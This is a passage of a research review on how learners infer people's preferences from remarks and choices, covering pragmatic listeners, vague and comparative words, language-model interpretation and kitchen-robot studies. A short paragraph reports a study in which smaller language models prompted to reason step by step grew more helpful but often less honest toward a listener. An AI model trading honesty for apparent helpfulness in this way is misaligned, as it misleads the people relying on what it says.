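Sumers and colleagues then recruited 119 people to act as guides, and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, which gave 2,772 sentences. The guides first learned the value of every feature. For each tourist, they saw whether the tourist would visit one, two or four patches, then chose an instruction or a description from menus. Nobody told them how the tourists did, so their choices reflected what they thought would help.

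Nearly everyone used both kinds of sentence. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the others, as the theory predicts.

The researchers gave the sentences to several listeners and calculated the average reward each would earn across all patches. Picking at random would earn 0, and picking with full knowledge of the values would earn 1.75. They also let each listener keep learning from its own picks and measured its regret, or lost reward, over 25 picks.

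| Listener | Future reward | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | not applicable | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The last listener doesn't know how far ahead the guide was thinking, so it considers several horizons and adds up the results:

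P(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H P(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w)

Here, s is the patch the guide could see. An instruction makes a short horizon more likely and a description makes a long one more likely, so the type of sentence helps the listener decide how far to generalise. The listener that inferred the horizon earned slightly more future reward than the one that knew the true horizon, which suggests that people didn't plan exactly according to the formula. The listener that knew the horizon did better on regret, which Sumers and colleagues attribute to the extra uncertainty in inferring the horizon.

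The average combines different results for the two kinds of sentence. The listener that infers the horizon earned 0.42 more than the literal one on the 1,203 instructions, but 0.07 less on the 1,569 descriptions.

Part of the gain on instructions comes from the literal listener's limited use of them. It guesses whenever the named mushroom is missing. In the regret test, it also kept following instructions after its own experience pointed to something better, and 57% of the instructions named a mushroom other than the best kind. A guide might say "take the solid green one" only because this patch has no spotted green one, without meaning the instruction to apply elsewhere.

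The loss on descriptions has a different cause. The guide in the model cares only about the tourist's reward, and a false sentence can raise it. A literal listener who hears "spotted is worth +1" sometimes picks another mushroom, and earns 0.56 in an average patch. If the guide exaggerates and says +2, the listener picks spotted mushrooms more consistently and earns 0.64. The pragmatic listener therefore expects exaggeration, and gives substantial probability to values other than the one it hears. But the participants almost always told the truth, so it was correct to take their descriptions literally.

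A listener that interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.98 on these sentences, more than any listener in the table. Sumers and colleagues suggest a similar approach, which is to model the speaker as valuing truth as well as reward.

*How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) put language models in the role of a guide speaking to a listener. Asking smaller models to reason step by step made them more helpful to the listener but often less honest. A listener tuned to truthful people could misjudge descriptions written by such a model.

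The experiment also avoids the problem of people misunderstanding their own reasons, because the guides had just memorised the values. It shows how well a listener can recover values from an informed and helpful speaker, but someone describing her own tastes may be neither informed nor helpful.

### Mistaking a passer-by for a teacher

A pragmatic listener depends on its model of the speaker, and that model may be wrong. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to treat someone who is teaching as someone who is only doing the task, or the reverse. They studied demonstrations, but the argument also applies to sentences.

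Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and starts with even odds. It sees a person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, someone who is just walking somewhere takes each route half the time, while someone who wants to teach the robot that grass is allowed would always take the grass.

A robot that assumes the person is just walking lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 50% to 33%. If the person was teaching, the robot was right to lower the probability but should have lowered it further. A robot that assumes the person is teaching concludes that grass is forbidden. If the person was just walking, that robot is certain when it should still assign a 33% probability to grass being allowed.

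Milli and Dragan proved that this holds generally when the person and the robot share the same goal. Call the two kinds of person literal and teaching, and name each robot after the person it expects. The payoffs rank as follows, with ties possible:

1. a teaching person with a robot that expects teaching
2. a teaching person with a literal robot
3. a literal person with a literal robot
4. a literal person with a robot that expects teaching

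The proof compares each pair with the next. The first pair does at least as well as the second because its robot is the best response to a teacher. The second does at least as well as the third because a teacher, by definition, improves on literal behaviour when paired with a literal robot. The third does at least as well as the fourth because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. A robot that wrongly expects a teacher therefore never does better than one that wrongly expects a literal person.

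They checked this with data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which cost them points. For one group, half the aim was to show a future learner which colours were safe. As predicted, the robot that expected teaching did worst with people who weren't teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

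Some of those people don't seem to have taught in the way the model assumed, because the teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that used the teaching model fell to 90%, while the accuracy of the literal robot hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody identified.

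Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what they want. In their example, two kinds of people produce three kinds of behaviour, and both kinds of people sometimes produce the middle one. One model assigns the recorded behaviour four times the probability that the other does. But it attributes cases of the middle behaviour evenly to the two kinds of people, when one kind was responsible for two out of three. It gives the correct set of objectives a probability of 12.5%, compared with 14.8% for the model that predicts worse. Fitting a listener closely to what people say therefore does not guarantee that it will infer what they want.

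The mushroom guides had been told to help, so the assumption of a cooperative speaker was largely correct. That is why the results look like a counterexample, with even the pragmatic listeners that used a fixed and often wrong horizon beating the literal one. The assumption failed on the descriptions, and there the literal listener did better. It may fail more often in a kitchen. A remark the woman makes while she is busy with something else may not be the most informative one she could have made, and a robot that treats it as a deliberately chosen lesson will read too much into what she left out.

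### Remarks people write themselves

The guides picked their sentences from a list of 25. The earlier *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) let people type whatever they liked. In each of 104 pairs, one person steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes. The other could see what each shape was worth and sent messages after each of ten rounds.

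Their method turns a message into two things: a sentiment ζ, which is a number for how positive or negative it is, and a list f of the features it is about. It then assumes that

ζ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + noise

and estimates the weights w by regression. The form of the message determines the features. "I think Yellow is bad" is about yellow, so its sentiment of −16 counts against yellow. "Top left would have been better" is about whatever shapes were in the top left corner. "Keep it up excellent" is about the shapes the learner had just collected. General praise of this kind therefore carries information only if the learner remembers what it did.

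About 63% of rounds included praise or criticism, 34% included descriptions and 6% included instructions. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved. They gave instructions much less often than the mushroom guides did, probably because a whole route is harder to put into words than a single mushroom.

The researchers then paired new teachers with artificial learners. A literal version of the method learned successfully, and a pragmatic version, which added assumptions about how teachers talk, performed almost as well as human learners. The human learners had the advantage of seeing their score, which the artificial learners couldn't see.

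*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studies messages that are both instructions and descriptions. For example, a customer looks at three flights and says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", which is the most expensive. A system that only follows the instruction books the flight. One that infers preferences from the booking might conclude that she likes JetBlue or that she likes expensive flights. But she called it "the JetBlue flight" rather than "the expensive one", which suggests that the airline mattered more. She may still prefer cheap flights, all else being equal.

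Their speaker model is a mixture of two reasons for saying something:

P(u | θ, M) = α × P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

Here θ is the customer's reward function and M is the set of flights on offer. P_action is the probability of the sentence if she only wants to pick out the best flight in this set. P_reward is its probability if she is describing her preferences in general. The weight α, which the researchers call nearsightedness, works much like 1/H in the mushroom task. Unlike the mushroom guide, the customer has no incentive to exaggerate, because P_reward comes from descriptions that people gave.

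Suppose one customer likes only JetBlue and another likes only expensive flights, and both want the same flight. When picking out the flight, each calls it "the JetBlue flight" half the time. When describing their preferences, the first mentions JetBlue 90% of the time and the second 10%. If the two purposes get equal weight (α = 0.5), the first customer says "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. A listener that initially thought the two customers equally likely would be 70% sure, after hearing the phrase, that the speaker likes JetBlue. It would be 50% sure if it considered only which flight the customer wanted, and 90% sure if it treated the phrase purely as a description of preferences.

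To test the model, Lin and colleagues built a dataset called FLIGHTPREF. They paired online workers as customer and assistant and gave each customer a randomly chosen reward function over eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops. In each round the assistant could guess the customer's preferred flight or ask for a message. Both players lost points for a wrong guess, so customers had a reason to reveal preferences that would be useful later. The workers wrote 2,568 messages in 813 games. Some described a single option ("i like the flight that is $64") and others a general preference ("anything but american").

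The researchers used the 91 highest-scoring games for testing. After each message, the model estimated the customer's reward function and used it to choose a flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three.

| What the model learns from | Correct choices on new flights |
|---|---|
| Only the flight the message refers to | 52.8% |
| Only the message as a description | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

The combined model was 12% better in relative terms than the model that used only the flight. Most of that gain came from treating the words as a description, since the combined model beat the description-only version by just 1.3 points. The combined model did about as well as a model with perfect information about three of the eight features and none about the rest (60.2%). These results come from customers and assistants who communicated unusually well.

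Choosing the better of the two single-source models for each round, with hindsight, would have raised accuracy to 62.9%. So the hard part is telling whether a message expresses a preference or only identifies an option. "I like the cheap jetblue flight" might express a fondness for JetBlue, or it might just be the shortest way to identify one flight. A word like "cheap" also doesn't specify how low the price should be.

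### Where choices come in

Neither the mushroom study nor the flight study had participants who gave only comparison feedback, so neither shows whether sentences are better than choices. The flight-only model comes close to testing this, because picking one flight out of three is a choice. Descriptions helped most in the early messages, when customers mentioned their strongest preferences. Later messages tended to repeat those preferences, while each new flight choice gave some information about all eight features, including ones the customer never mentioned. Lin and colleagues expect choices to be even more useful in complex settings, where trade-offs between features are hard to put into words.

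This comparison understates the value of choices as evidence, because the model had to infer from the message which flight the customer meant, and it was right only 74% of the time. When the researchers skipped the rounds where it identified the wrong flight, the combined model's lead over the description-only model grew to 6% after six messages. They point out that a booking page could avoid the problem by having the customer click on the flight as well as describe it. With the kitchen robot, the woman could similarly pick a recording and say what she liked about it.

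### Language models as listeners

RSA needs a list of the things a speaker might have said, and nobody can write one for ordinary conversation. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a language model to generate these alternatives. A language model can also interpret the remark directly, without RSA's formulas, but this works only if the model goes beyond the literal meaning when it should.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether language models infer what people mean beyond what they literally say. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models interpret "if" sentences. People often take "if the stove is on, keep your distance" to imply that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off, although the sentence doesn't strictly say so. The models handled literal meanings well, but they tended to choose the literal interpretation when it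 competed with a richer one. Training can reduce this tendency. In *PragReST* (2026), a model wrote practice problems about implied meaning, removed the bad ones and trained on the rest, without any human labels. It then favoured intended meanings over literal ones more often than before.

Other evidence can also fill in what a remark leaves out. If someone says only "stay away", a robot can't tell whether to avoid the laptop, the table or the person. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to infer what the speaker meant from their demonstrations, then makes the reward learner ignore irrelevant features.

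None of this work tests whether a language model can infer a reward function from remarks alone. The closest large test uses a simplified version of Lin and colleagues' flight task, with choices as the evidence. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models recommended flights to 624 simulated customers, each with fixed preferences over four features. After each of five rounds, the model saw which of three flights the customer preferred. After the fifth round, a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly picked the customer's preferred flight in 81% of new sets. Eight language models scored between 37% and 58%, and most barely improved after the first round. Guessing would score 33%, and people in the same role scored 47%.

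The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but their failures are still informative. In one variation, the researchers added a written account of the customer's preferences to the prompt of a small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the share of correct recommendations barely rose, from 37% to 38%. When they instead asked the model to rate how much the customer cared about each feature, and calculated the recommendation from those ratings, adding the account raised accuracy from 48% to 62%. The model could extract preferences from the account but made little use of them when it chose the recommendation itself. A system that uses a language model to interpret remarks may therefore do better if ordinary software makes the final decision, at least where a short list of features covers what people care about.

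Qiu and colleagues also trained three small models to imitate the Bayesian program, including its early wrong guesses. This raised their accuracy to 68% to 76%, compared with 53% to 62% for training on the correct answers. The benefit carried over to hotels and online shopping. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of these models and found estimates of the customer's preferences in the middle layers. The models trained on correct answers had less accurate estimates and didn't make full use of them in their recommendations.

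Finally, Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated customers with 500 people, who rated how much they cared about each feature and then chose flights. Every system did worse with them, including the exact Bayesian program, mainly because people's choices didn't always fit the preferences they had just stated. For those whose choices did fit, the model trained to imitate the Bayesian program did much better than the untrained one. For the others, a system that booked flights exactly according to their stated preferences would still have booked some they didn't choose, and the experiment can't show whether the rating or the choice was the mistake.

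## Interpreting vague and comparative words

A learner may correctly infer that a remark expresses a lasting preference and still not know how to act on it, because everyday words rarely come with quantities. Suppose the woman in the kitchen tells the robot arm "move faster", "not so close" and "be careful around that stove". Each remark leaves five gaps for the learner to fill, and common sense suggests answers like these:

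| Gap | "Move faster" | "Not so close" | "Be careful around that stove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which feature she means | The arm's speed, or the time the task takes | Distance from the stove, from the pan or from her | Distance, speed, height, grip or all of them |
| What she is comparing with | The movement she just saw, or its slowest part | The nearest point of that movement | That movement, or how the arm usually moves |
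| How big a change she wants | Any increase fits the words | Any increase fits the words | The words name no quantity |
| Where to stop | Before the arm drops the spoon | Before the spoon is out of reach | Before the arm avoids the stove altogether |
| What the arm may give up | Some smoothness, but probably not clearance | A few seconds | Many seconds, but not the spoon |

The feature she means by "be careful" is the hardest to identify. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend the kitchen study in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*. They built the study's training sentences around three features: the speed of the robot's hand, its distance from the pan and how well it picked up the spoon. A learner with only these features would have to interpret "be careful" as some mixture of them, even if she was worried about a dangling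 cable.

The size of the change affects the next movement, while the stopping point affects the reward function. If the arm moves at 30 centimetres per second and she would like 60, speeding up by 5 is too little, but she can repeat herself. A learner that puts a positive weight on speed makes a worse mistake, because it has concluded that faster is always better. One alternative is a reward that peaks at an ideal speed s*:

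R = −(speed − s*)²

"Move faster" then shows only that s* is above 30. If she later says "slower" when the arm moves at 70, s* is between 30 and 70.

The remark also doesn't show what she would give up for more speed. The arm might save time by taking a shorter path close to the stove. She presumably wants more speed with everything else unchanged, but a faster arm also takes longer to stop, so the learner may not be able to change only the speed.

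### Thresholds and comparisons

Linguists call words like "fast", "close" and "expensive" gradable adjectives, because things can have these properties to different degrees. On the usual analysis, the plain form of the adjective needs a threshold θ, while the comparative form needs only two things to compare:

"A is fast": speed(A) ≥ θ

"B is faster than A": speed(B) > speed(A)

The threshold depends on the comparison class, which is the set of things the speaker is measuring against. *Fixing free parameters*, a chapter on vagueness in an online textbook, gives the example of "expensive", which means something different for a sweater than for a laptop. Similarly, 40 centimetres per second might be fast for an arm carrying soup and slow for one clearing empty plates.

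A comparative indicates the direction of a difference but not its size. In *Vagueness and Comparison*, Kennedy describes a form like "taller" as putting two things in order on a scale. One of his examples is that the Eiffel Tower in Paris, France is taller than the one in Paris, Texas, which would be true even if the difference were a millimetre. Similarly, "not so close" means farther away than the distance the speaker has just seen, by an unspecified amount.

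In the kitchen robot's training, a pair of trajectories could carry the label "move faster" whenever the second was faster than the first, by any amount. Hirota and colleagues also represented each sentence as a vector in a learned space and kept all the vectors at about the same length, so they could capture little of the difference between "a touch faster" and "much faster".

Some gradable words leave less to interpretation than others. Kennedy and McNally, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, classify them by whether their scale has endpoints and whether their standard depends on context. "Flat" and "closed" have a natural standard at the end of a scale, so "keep the pan flat" is easier to follow than "carry the pan slowly", where the standard depends on context.

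Even when the comparison class is clear, a word like "fast" has no sharp boundary. Philosophers call this tolerance, which van Rooij, in *Vagueness and linguistics*, explains as insensitivity to small changes. If 50 centimetres per second is fast, surely 49.9 is too. But 500 such steps would imply that a stationary arm is fast. A learner can avoid this conclusion by treating the threshold as uncertain, so that each small step slightly lowers the probability that the speed counts as fast.

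### Working out what "fast" means

Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed a model in which a listener infers the threshold and the speed together. It adds θ to the Rational Speech Acts formulas for a pragmatic listener:

speaker: P(u | s, θ) ∝ exp(α × (log P(s | u, θ) − cost of u))

listener: P(s, θ | "fast") ∝ P(s) × P(θ) × P("fast" | s, θ)

Here s is the arm's speed, u is what the speaker says, and α is how reliably she picks the most useful option. P(s | u, θ) is what a literal listener would believe. The speaker can say "fast", at a cost of 1, or say nothing, at a cost of 0. The example below takes these costs and α = 2 from *Fixing free parameters*, but uses arm speeds instead of book prices.

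If the speed is at or above the threshold, the speaker's formula simplifies to

P("fast" | s, θ) = 1 / (1 + 7.39 × T²)

where T is the share of all movements that reach the threshold. If the threshold is 10 centimetres per second, every movement counts as fast, so the word is uninformative and she says it only 12% of the time. If the threshold is 60, 30% of movements reach it and she says "fast" for 60% of those.

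Suppose a learner is told that the arm was fast but didn't see it move. It starts with a bell-shaped prior over speeds and assigns each of the eight thresholds a probability of 12.5%.

| Centimetres per second | Probability of this speed before | Probability of this speed after "fast" | Probability of this threshold after "fast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 1% | 11% |
| 20 | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| 30 | 15% | 6% | 13% |
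| 40 | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| 50 | 20% | 18% | 17% |
| 60 | 15% | 22% | 17% |
| 70 | 10% | 23% | 12% |
| 80 | 5% | 16% | 5% |

The learner's expected speed rises from 45 to 58, but its estimate of where "fast" begins is still very uncertain. The two lowest thresholds become slightly less likely, because the speaker would rarely use the word if nearly every movement counted as fast. Only the highest threshold becomes much less likely, because few movements would reach it.

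Now suppose the arm was carrying soup, and that speeds for carrying soup have the same distribution but halved, from 5 to 40. If she means "fast for carrying soup", every speed in the result halves, so the learner expects an average of 29 instead of 58.

If the learner doesn't know which comparison class she means, the speed can help it work that out. Suppose the learner measured the arm's speed at 40 while the arm carried soup. She would call this fast 43% of the time if she were comparing it with other soup-carrying movements, but only 8% of the time if she were comparing it with all movements. If the two classes were equally likely beforehand, then once she calls the movement fast, the learner can be 85% sure that she means fast for carrying soup. People reason similarly when, as the textbook chapter points out, they hear that a gymnast is tall and probably take this to mean tall for a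 gymnast.

### How much people differ

Researchers have studied what numbers people attach to vague words, most thoroughly for words about probability. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects several earlier studies. In one from 1967, people put "likely" at 72% on average. In another from 1982, the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%.

The average meaning people give a vague word can hide disagreement between them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses a benchmark that Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz compiled from 20 studies. Its average for "possible" is about 37%, but people's answers cluster near 0% and near 50%. A learner that took "possible" to mean 37% would misunderstand both groups.

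People may agree on the order of things even when they disagree about where a word like "funny" starts to apply. Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou (2021), in *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation*, tested this for films. A soft attribute is a property, such as "funny" or "violent", that has no agreed definition or official record. For each of 60 soft attributes, people sorted about ten films they had seen by whether each had less of the attribute than a reference film, about as much, or more.

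The agreement scores ranged from 0.96 for "scary" to 0.77 for "overrated". The formula gives a pair of films 0.5 even when two raters put it in opposite orders, so two people answering at random would average about 0.75. Raters therefore agreed almost completely about which films were scarier or more violent (0.95), but barely more than chance about which were more overrated. "Less violent" should be a fairly reliable guide to the direction someone means, even though two people may disagree about how much violence is "too violent".

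"Be careful" is harder to interpret because people may have different features in mind. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, measured how open descriptions are to interpretation, which they call softness, using 50 descriptions of what a school essay should be like. They asked 62 people to write their interpretations of some descriptions and rate the softness of others. Descriptions with more distinct interpretations tended to get higher softness ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But the two researchers who grouped the interpretations often disagreed about which ones meant the same thing, so the number of meanings is approximate.

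### How closely language models match people

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 probability words. Ranked by the models' average numbers, the words had the same order as when ranked by people's. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Models also tended to give higher numbers than people for "unlikely" and "improbable".

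The models' numbers for opposite words were also more symmetrical than people's. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, whereas the models' add up to about 96, closer to the 100 that perfect symmetry would give. When the researchers also asked for an explanation, each model's answers usually became more consistent, but the models differed more from one another. A model's consistency is therefore weak evidence that its number is right.

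A small 2025 model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had more trouble with the size of a change. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) gave it instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and recorded the percentage of time it assigned. He tried ten words, 30 times each. At the most predictable setting, the ten words produced only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave a median of 50%, "moderately" gave 45%, and "drastically" and "dramatically" both gave 70%.

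These instructions didn't mention the current percentage. When Tabach added it, the choice of word still affected the result if the starting value was low. From 0% or 5%, strong words led to results about 40 percentage points higher than weak ones. From 75%, all ten words led to 80%. From 89%, the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs, even though every instruction asked for an increase.

Tabach has no human answers for comparison, and people might also make smaller changes when there is less room. But someone who says "slightly" or "mildly" would at least expect less change than someone who says "moderately". When the instruction gave an exact number, the model followed it exactly.

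How well a model matches people can also depend on how researchers question it. *VAQUUM* (2025) gave models images and tested them on phrases such as "a lot of". The two models that best matched human ratings did so when asked about the amount. When asked the more general question "How would you describe the image?", they favoured "a lot of" whatever the picture showed.

### Keeping several meanings open

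A learner can take every plausible meaning into account instead of choosing one. Suppose the woman who called the arm fast adds that it mustn't go fast tomorrow. The table above gives 50 and 60 as the two most likely thresholds, with 60 slightly ahead. A learner that settled on 60 would allow a speed of 50, although there is a 66% chance that she would call this fast. The arm would have to slow to 20 to reduce that chance to 23%. Considering every plausible threshold avoids a confident mistake, but it may make the robot annoyingly slow.

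Bıyık, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, tested the idea with film recommendations. Their system represents films as points in a space and a word like "funny" as a direction. Because it learns the direction from sparse data, it keeps a probability distribution over directions and averages over them when it interprets an answer:

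P(answer | preferences) = average over meanings of P(answer | preferences, meaning)

In one model, a person imagines an ideal film and asks for "more funny" if the ideal is funnier than what the system shows. The ideal can't be extreme in every way at once, so the model limits how much funnier the film should be. Allowing for several possible meanings improved a score for recommendation quality by up to 10% to 20% over treating the best guess as certain. However, the users were simulated, and their meanings came from the same distribution that the system assumed, whereas a real person's meaning might lie outside it.

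### Asking a question

The learner could ask, "Do you mean farther from the stove or from the pan?" Asking takes the person's time, and the answer may be as vague as the remark.

Holter and colleagues built a system that decides when to ask a person a question about their description of a quality. A language model writes ten possible interpretations of the description, and the system estimates softness from how much the interpretations differ. If the estimate is high, the system asks a question first. Otherwise it proposes a way to measure the quality, which the person can accept, reject or refine. To compare the system with an ordinary chatbot that proposed measurements at every step, the researchers had 32 people each use both to define what they valued in essays.

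People rated the two systems about equally on how well they could express what they meant. Sixteen said they would choose the chatbot for a similar task, 12 would choose the new system and four had no preference. People described helpful questions from the chatbot too, so these results don't show that questions are useless. The experiment mainly tested whether estimating softness was a better way to decide when to ask.

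Estimated softness rose from one answer to the next 46% of the time and fell 48%. When one participant explained "strong reasoning" first as empirical evidence, then as credible sources, and then as the integration of findings, the estimate rose from 39 to 62 out of 100. Each answer made the participant's idea clearer but gave the system more to interpret.

Clarifying the words also didn't guarantee a good measurement, and a clear sentence is of little use if the learner can't connect it to measurable differences in behaviour. The researchers ran the measurements from both systems on 200 essays. Of these measurements, 63% relied on fixed word lists and 38% gave more than half the essays a score of zero.

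### Showing candidates

After the woman says "move faster", the robot could show her recordings of itself moving at 35, 45, 60 and 80 centimetres per second and let her pick one. This uses comparison feedback to settle what the language feedback meant. Her words identify speed as the feature to change, and her choice shows how fast she wants the robot to move. If she picks 60 over 80, the learner also has evidence that 80 is too fast for her. If the robot passes closer to the stove in some of the faster recordings, her choices show whether she will accept less distance from the stove in exchange for speed.

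Bıyık and colleagues tested a similar combination, in which simulated users picked their favourite of five films and then said whether they wanted more or less of some quality than that film had. This worked better than either question alone, and on real film data it improved the recommendation score by 10% to 20% over picking films alone. Each combined question required two answers, so some of the gain came from users' extra effort. Asking only about qualities worked worst, because some of what people liked about films had no matching word.

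With a robot, the woman also has to watch every candidate. If the learner misidentified the feature she meant, the candidates may all vary in the wrong one, such as distance from the stove when she is worried about drips.

### Learning one person's vocabulary

A learner that works with the same person for long enough can learn what she means by each word. Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, distinguish two ways people's meanings differ. Two people may rank films by violence the same way but have different thresholds for calling a film violent. Or they may use the same word for different things, as when "funny" means slapstick to one person and odd characters to another.

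To find a person's threshold for a word such as "violent", the researchers propose finding the cut-off that best separates the films that person has labelled "violent" from the other films they have labelled. To handle different senses of a word, their method divides people into groups, learns a meaning for each group, moves each person to the group whose meaning fits them best, and repeats. They tested this on real film labels by replacing "zombies", "ghosts" and "vampires" with the single label "monsters" and keeping only one of the three senses for each person. Allowing several senses raised accuracy from 0.72 to 0.89 with one of their methods.

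The main drawback of personal thresholds is the amount of data they need. Most people label few films, so Göpfert and colleagues warn that the thresholds will be noisy. They suggest narrowing them by asking questions such as "Do you consider this film violent?", but leave that for future work. Sharing meanings within a group needs less data from each person, but it assumes that each person uses words the way the rest of the group does.

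A personal vocabulary could also correct some mistaken explanations. If the woman says "too close" only when the arm crosses the open pan, a learner could work out that this is what she means by it.

### When vagueness helps

Sometimes a remark is vague because the speaker hasn't decided exactly what she wants. A woman who says "be careful around that stove" may have no particular distance in mind. If the robot asks whether 30 centimetres is enough, she may agree just because it suggested a number.

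Participants in Holter and colleagues' study had mixed experiences of being asked to be more specific. One said clarity was what mattered in a story and, when asked whether that was all, identified other qualities they valued. Another complained that the system kept asking whether stories should leave loose ends, which didn't interest them. A third felt that when the system asked how to tell a good essay, they were "coming up against its fundamental absence of taste".

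Vague words also let the listener use information that the speaker lacks. For example, the robot may be able to sense whether a burner is on. If told to "be careful", it can take a wide detour around a lit burner and a short one around a cold stove, while "stay 30 centimetres away" requires the same distance in both cases. The vague instruction works only if the robot understands that the danger is heat.

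The words alone don't show whether she has a particular distance in mind. Repeated choices between recordings could help. If she keeps picking a clearance of about 40 centimetres, she probably has a preference, and the learner should follow it. If her choices are scattered between 20 and 60, she may not mind, and the arm can take whichever of those routes is quickest. But she may also be unable to see the difference on a recording, in which case her choices are weak evidence of how she would feel standing next to the arm.

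## Robot experiments that compare sentences with choices

The kitchen study with the spoon is the most direct comparison of sentences with choices, because the same ten people taught the same robot arm both ways. Yang and colleagues published it in 2024. Hirota and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, reported its results again in 2025, along with a third user study and a way for the robot to pick its own questions.

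### Putting movements and sentences in one space

To act on "move faster", a robot must connect the words to a difference between trajectories. Yang and colleagues taught the robot this connection before anyone gave feedback. They collected pairs of trajectories and, for each pair, a sentence describing how the second differed from the first. The sentences expressed no preference, so "move faster" could be a correct label even if the robot's eventual user wanted it to slow down.

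One neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ. Another network, adapted from the language model T5, turns each sentence into a list of the same length, ψ. Training minimises

alignment loss = −log (1 / (1 + exp(−ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))))

The product ψ · (φ_B − φ_A) is large when the sentence's list ψ points in the same direction as the change from trajectory A's list to trajectory B's. The loss is again the Bradley–Terry loss, with "which trajectory is faster?" in place of "which trajectory is better?" An extra penalty keeps the norm of the sentence lists at about 1 and that of the trajectory lists at no more than about 1. In an earlier version, Tien and colleagues also required the network to rebuild each trajectory from its list, but the later papers dropped this requirement.

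The robot can use the space without learning a reward function. After each remark, it searches a stored set for the trajectory whose difference from the previous one best fits the remark. In simulation, the trajectories improved steadily but levelled off below the best one available. Because the method uses only the latest remark, the robot can go back and forth between a trajectory that is fast and one that is far from the stove.

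### Turning a remark into comparisons

To learn a reward function, the robot has to remember what the person said. Yang and colleagues do this by adding the sentence to the trajectory. If the person watches a trajectory φ and says "move farther from the stove", the learner constructs an imagined trajectory at φ + ψ. Nobody has recorded this trajectory, and the arm may not be able to perform it. The learner then fits a reward function with two kinds of Bradley–Terry comparison:

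loss = −log P(imagined over shown) − δ × average of log P(imagined over alternative)

The first term treats the remark as a choice of the imagined trajectory over the one she watched. The second term treats it as a choice of the imagined trajectory over several alternatives. To make these, the learner samples other sentences she could have used, such as "move slower", and adds each to the trajectory she watched. The weight on the second term, δ, was 1 in the 2024 version. At that weight, a remark counts about as much as two ordinary choices, because the loss averages over the alternatives.

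The table gives the probabilities for Tom, who only wants the arm to stay away from the stove, and Maya, who only wants it to move slowly. Each sentence is assumed to move the trajectory one unit along one feature.

| Comparison implied by "farther from the stove" | Tom | Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined trajectory over the one shown | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Over the result of "slower" | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Over the result of "faster" | 0.88 | 0.88 |
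| Over the result of "closer to the stove" | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The comparison with the displayed trajectory favours Tom as the speaker only slightly, but the comparison with "slower" favours him by about 7 to 1, because Maya would have asked for "slower" instead. This is a simple form of the reasoning a pragmatic listener uses. In simulations, the two terms worked better together than alone.

If the reward is a weighted sum, the starting trajectory cancels out of every comparison, so "farther from the stove" has the same effect whether the arm passed 5 centimetres from the stove or 50. Suppose the woman cares most about distance but has just watched a trajectory that already keeps well clear of the stove. She says "faster" because speed is the only thing left to fix, and the learner treats this as evidence that speed matters more to her than distance. Showing her many different trajectories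 reduces this error. A neural network, unlike a weighted sum, can also learn that the value of extra speed depends on the trajectory.

Imagined trajectories can also lie outside the region that real ones occupy. Suppose the numbers in the list are speed and distance from the stove, and the shown trajectory is at (0.5, 0.2). Adding "farther from the stove" at (0, 1) gives (0.5, 1.2), which has a length of 1.3, but training keeps real trajectories to a length of at most about 1. The learner therefore fits its reward function partly to movements unlike any the robot could choose.

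### Simulated teachers

Yang and colleagues first tested the method in two simulators. In Robosuite, a robot arm lifts a cube near a bottle, and in Meta-World, an arm presses a button. They wrote short sentences about features such as height and speed, with five features for Robosuite and three for Meta-World, and had GPT-3.5 expand these sets to 629 and 660 sentences, respectively.

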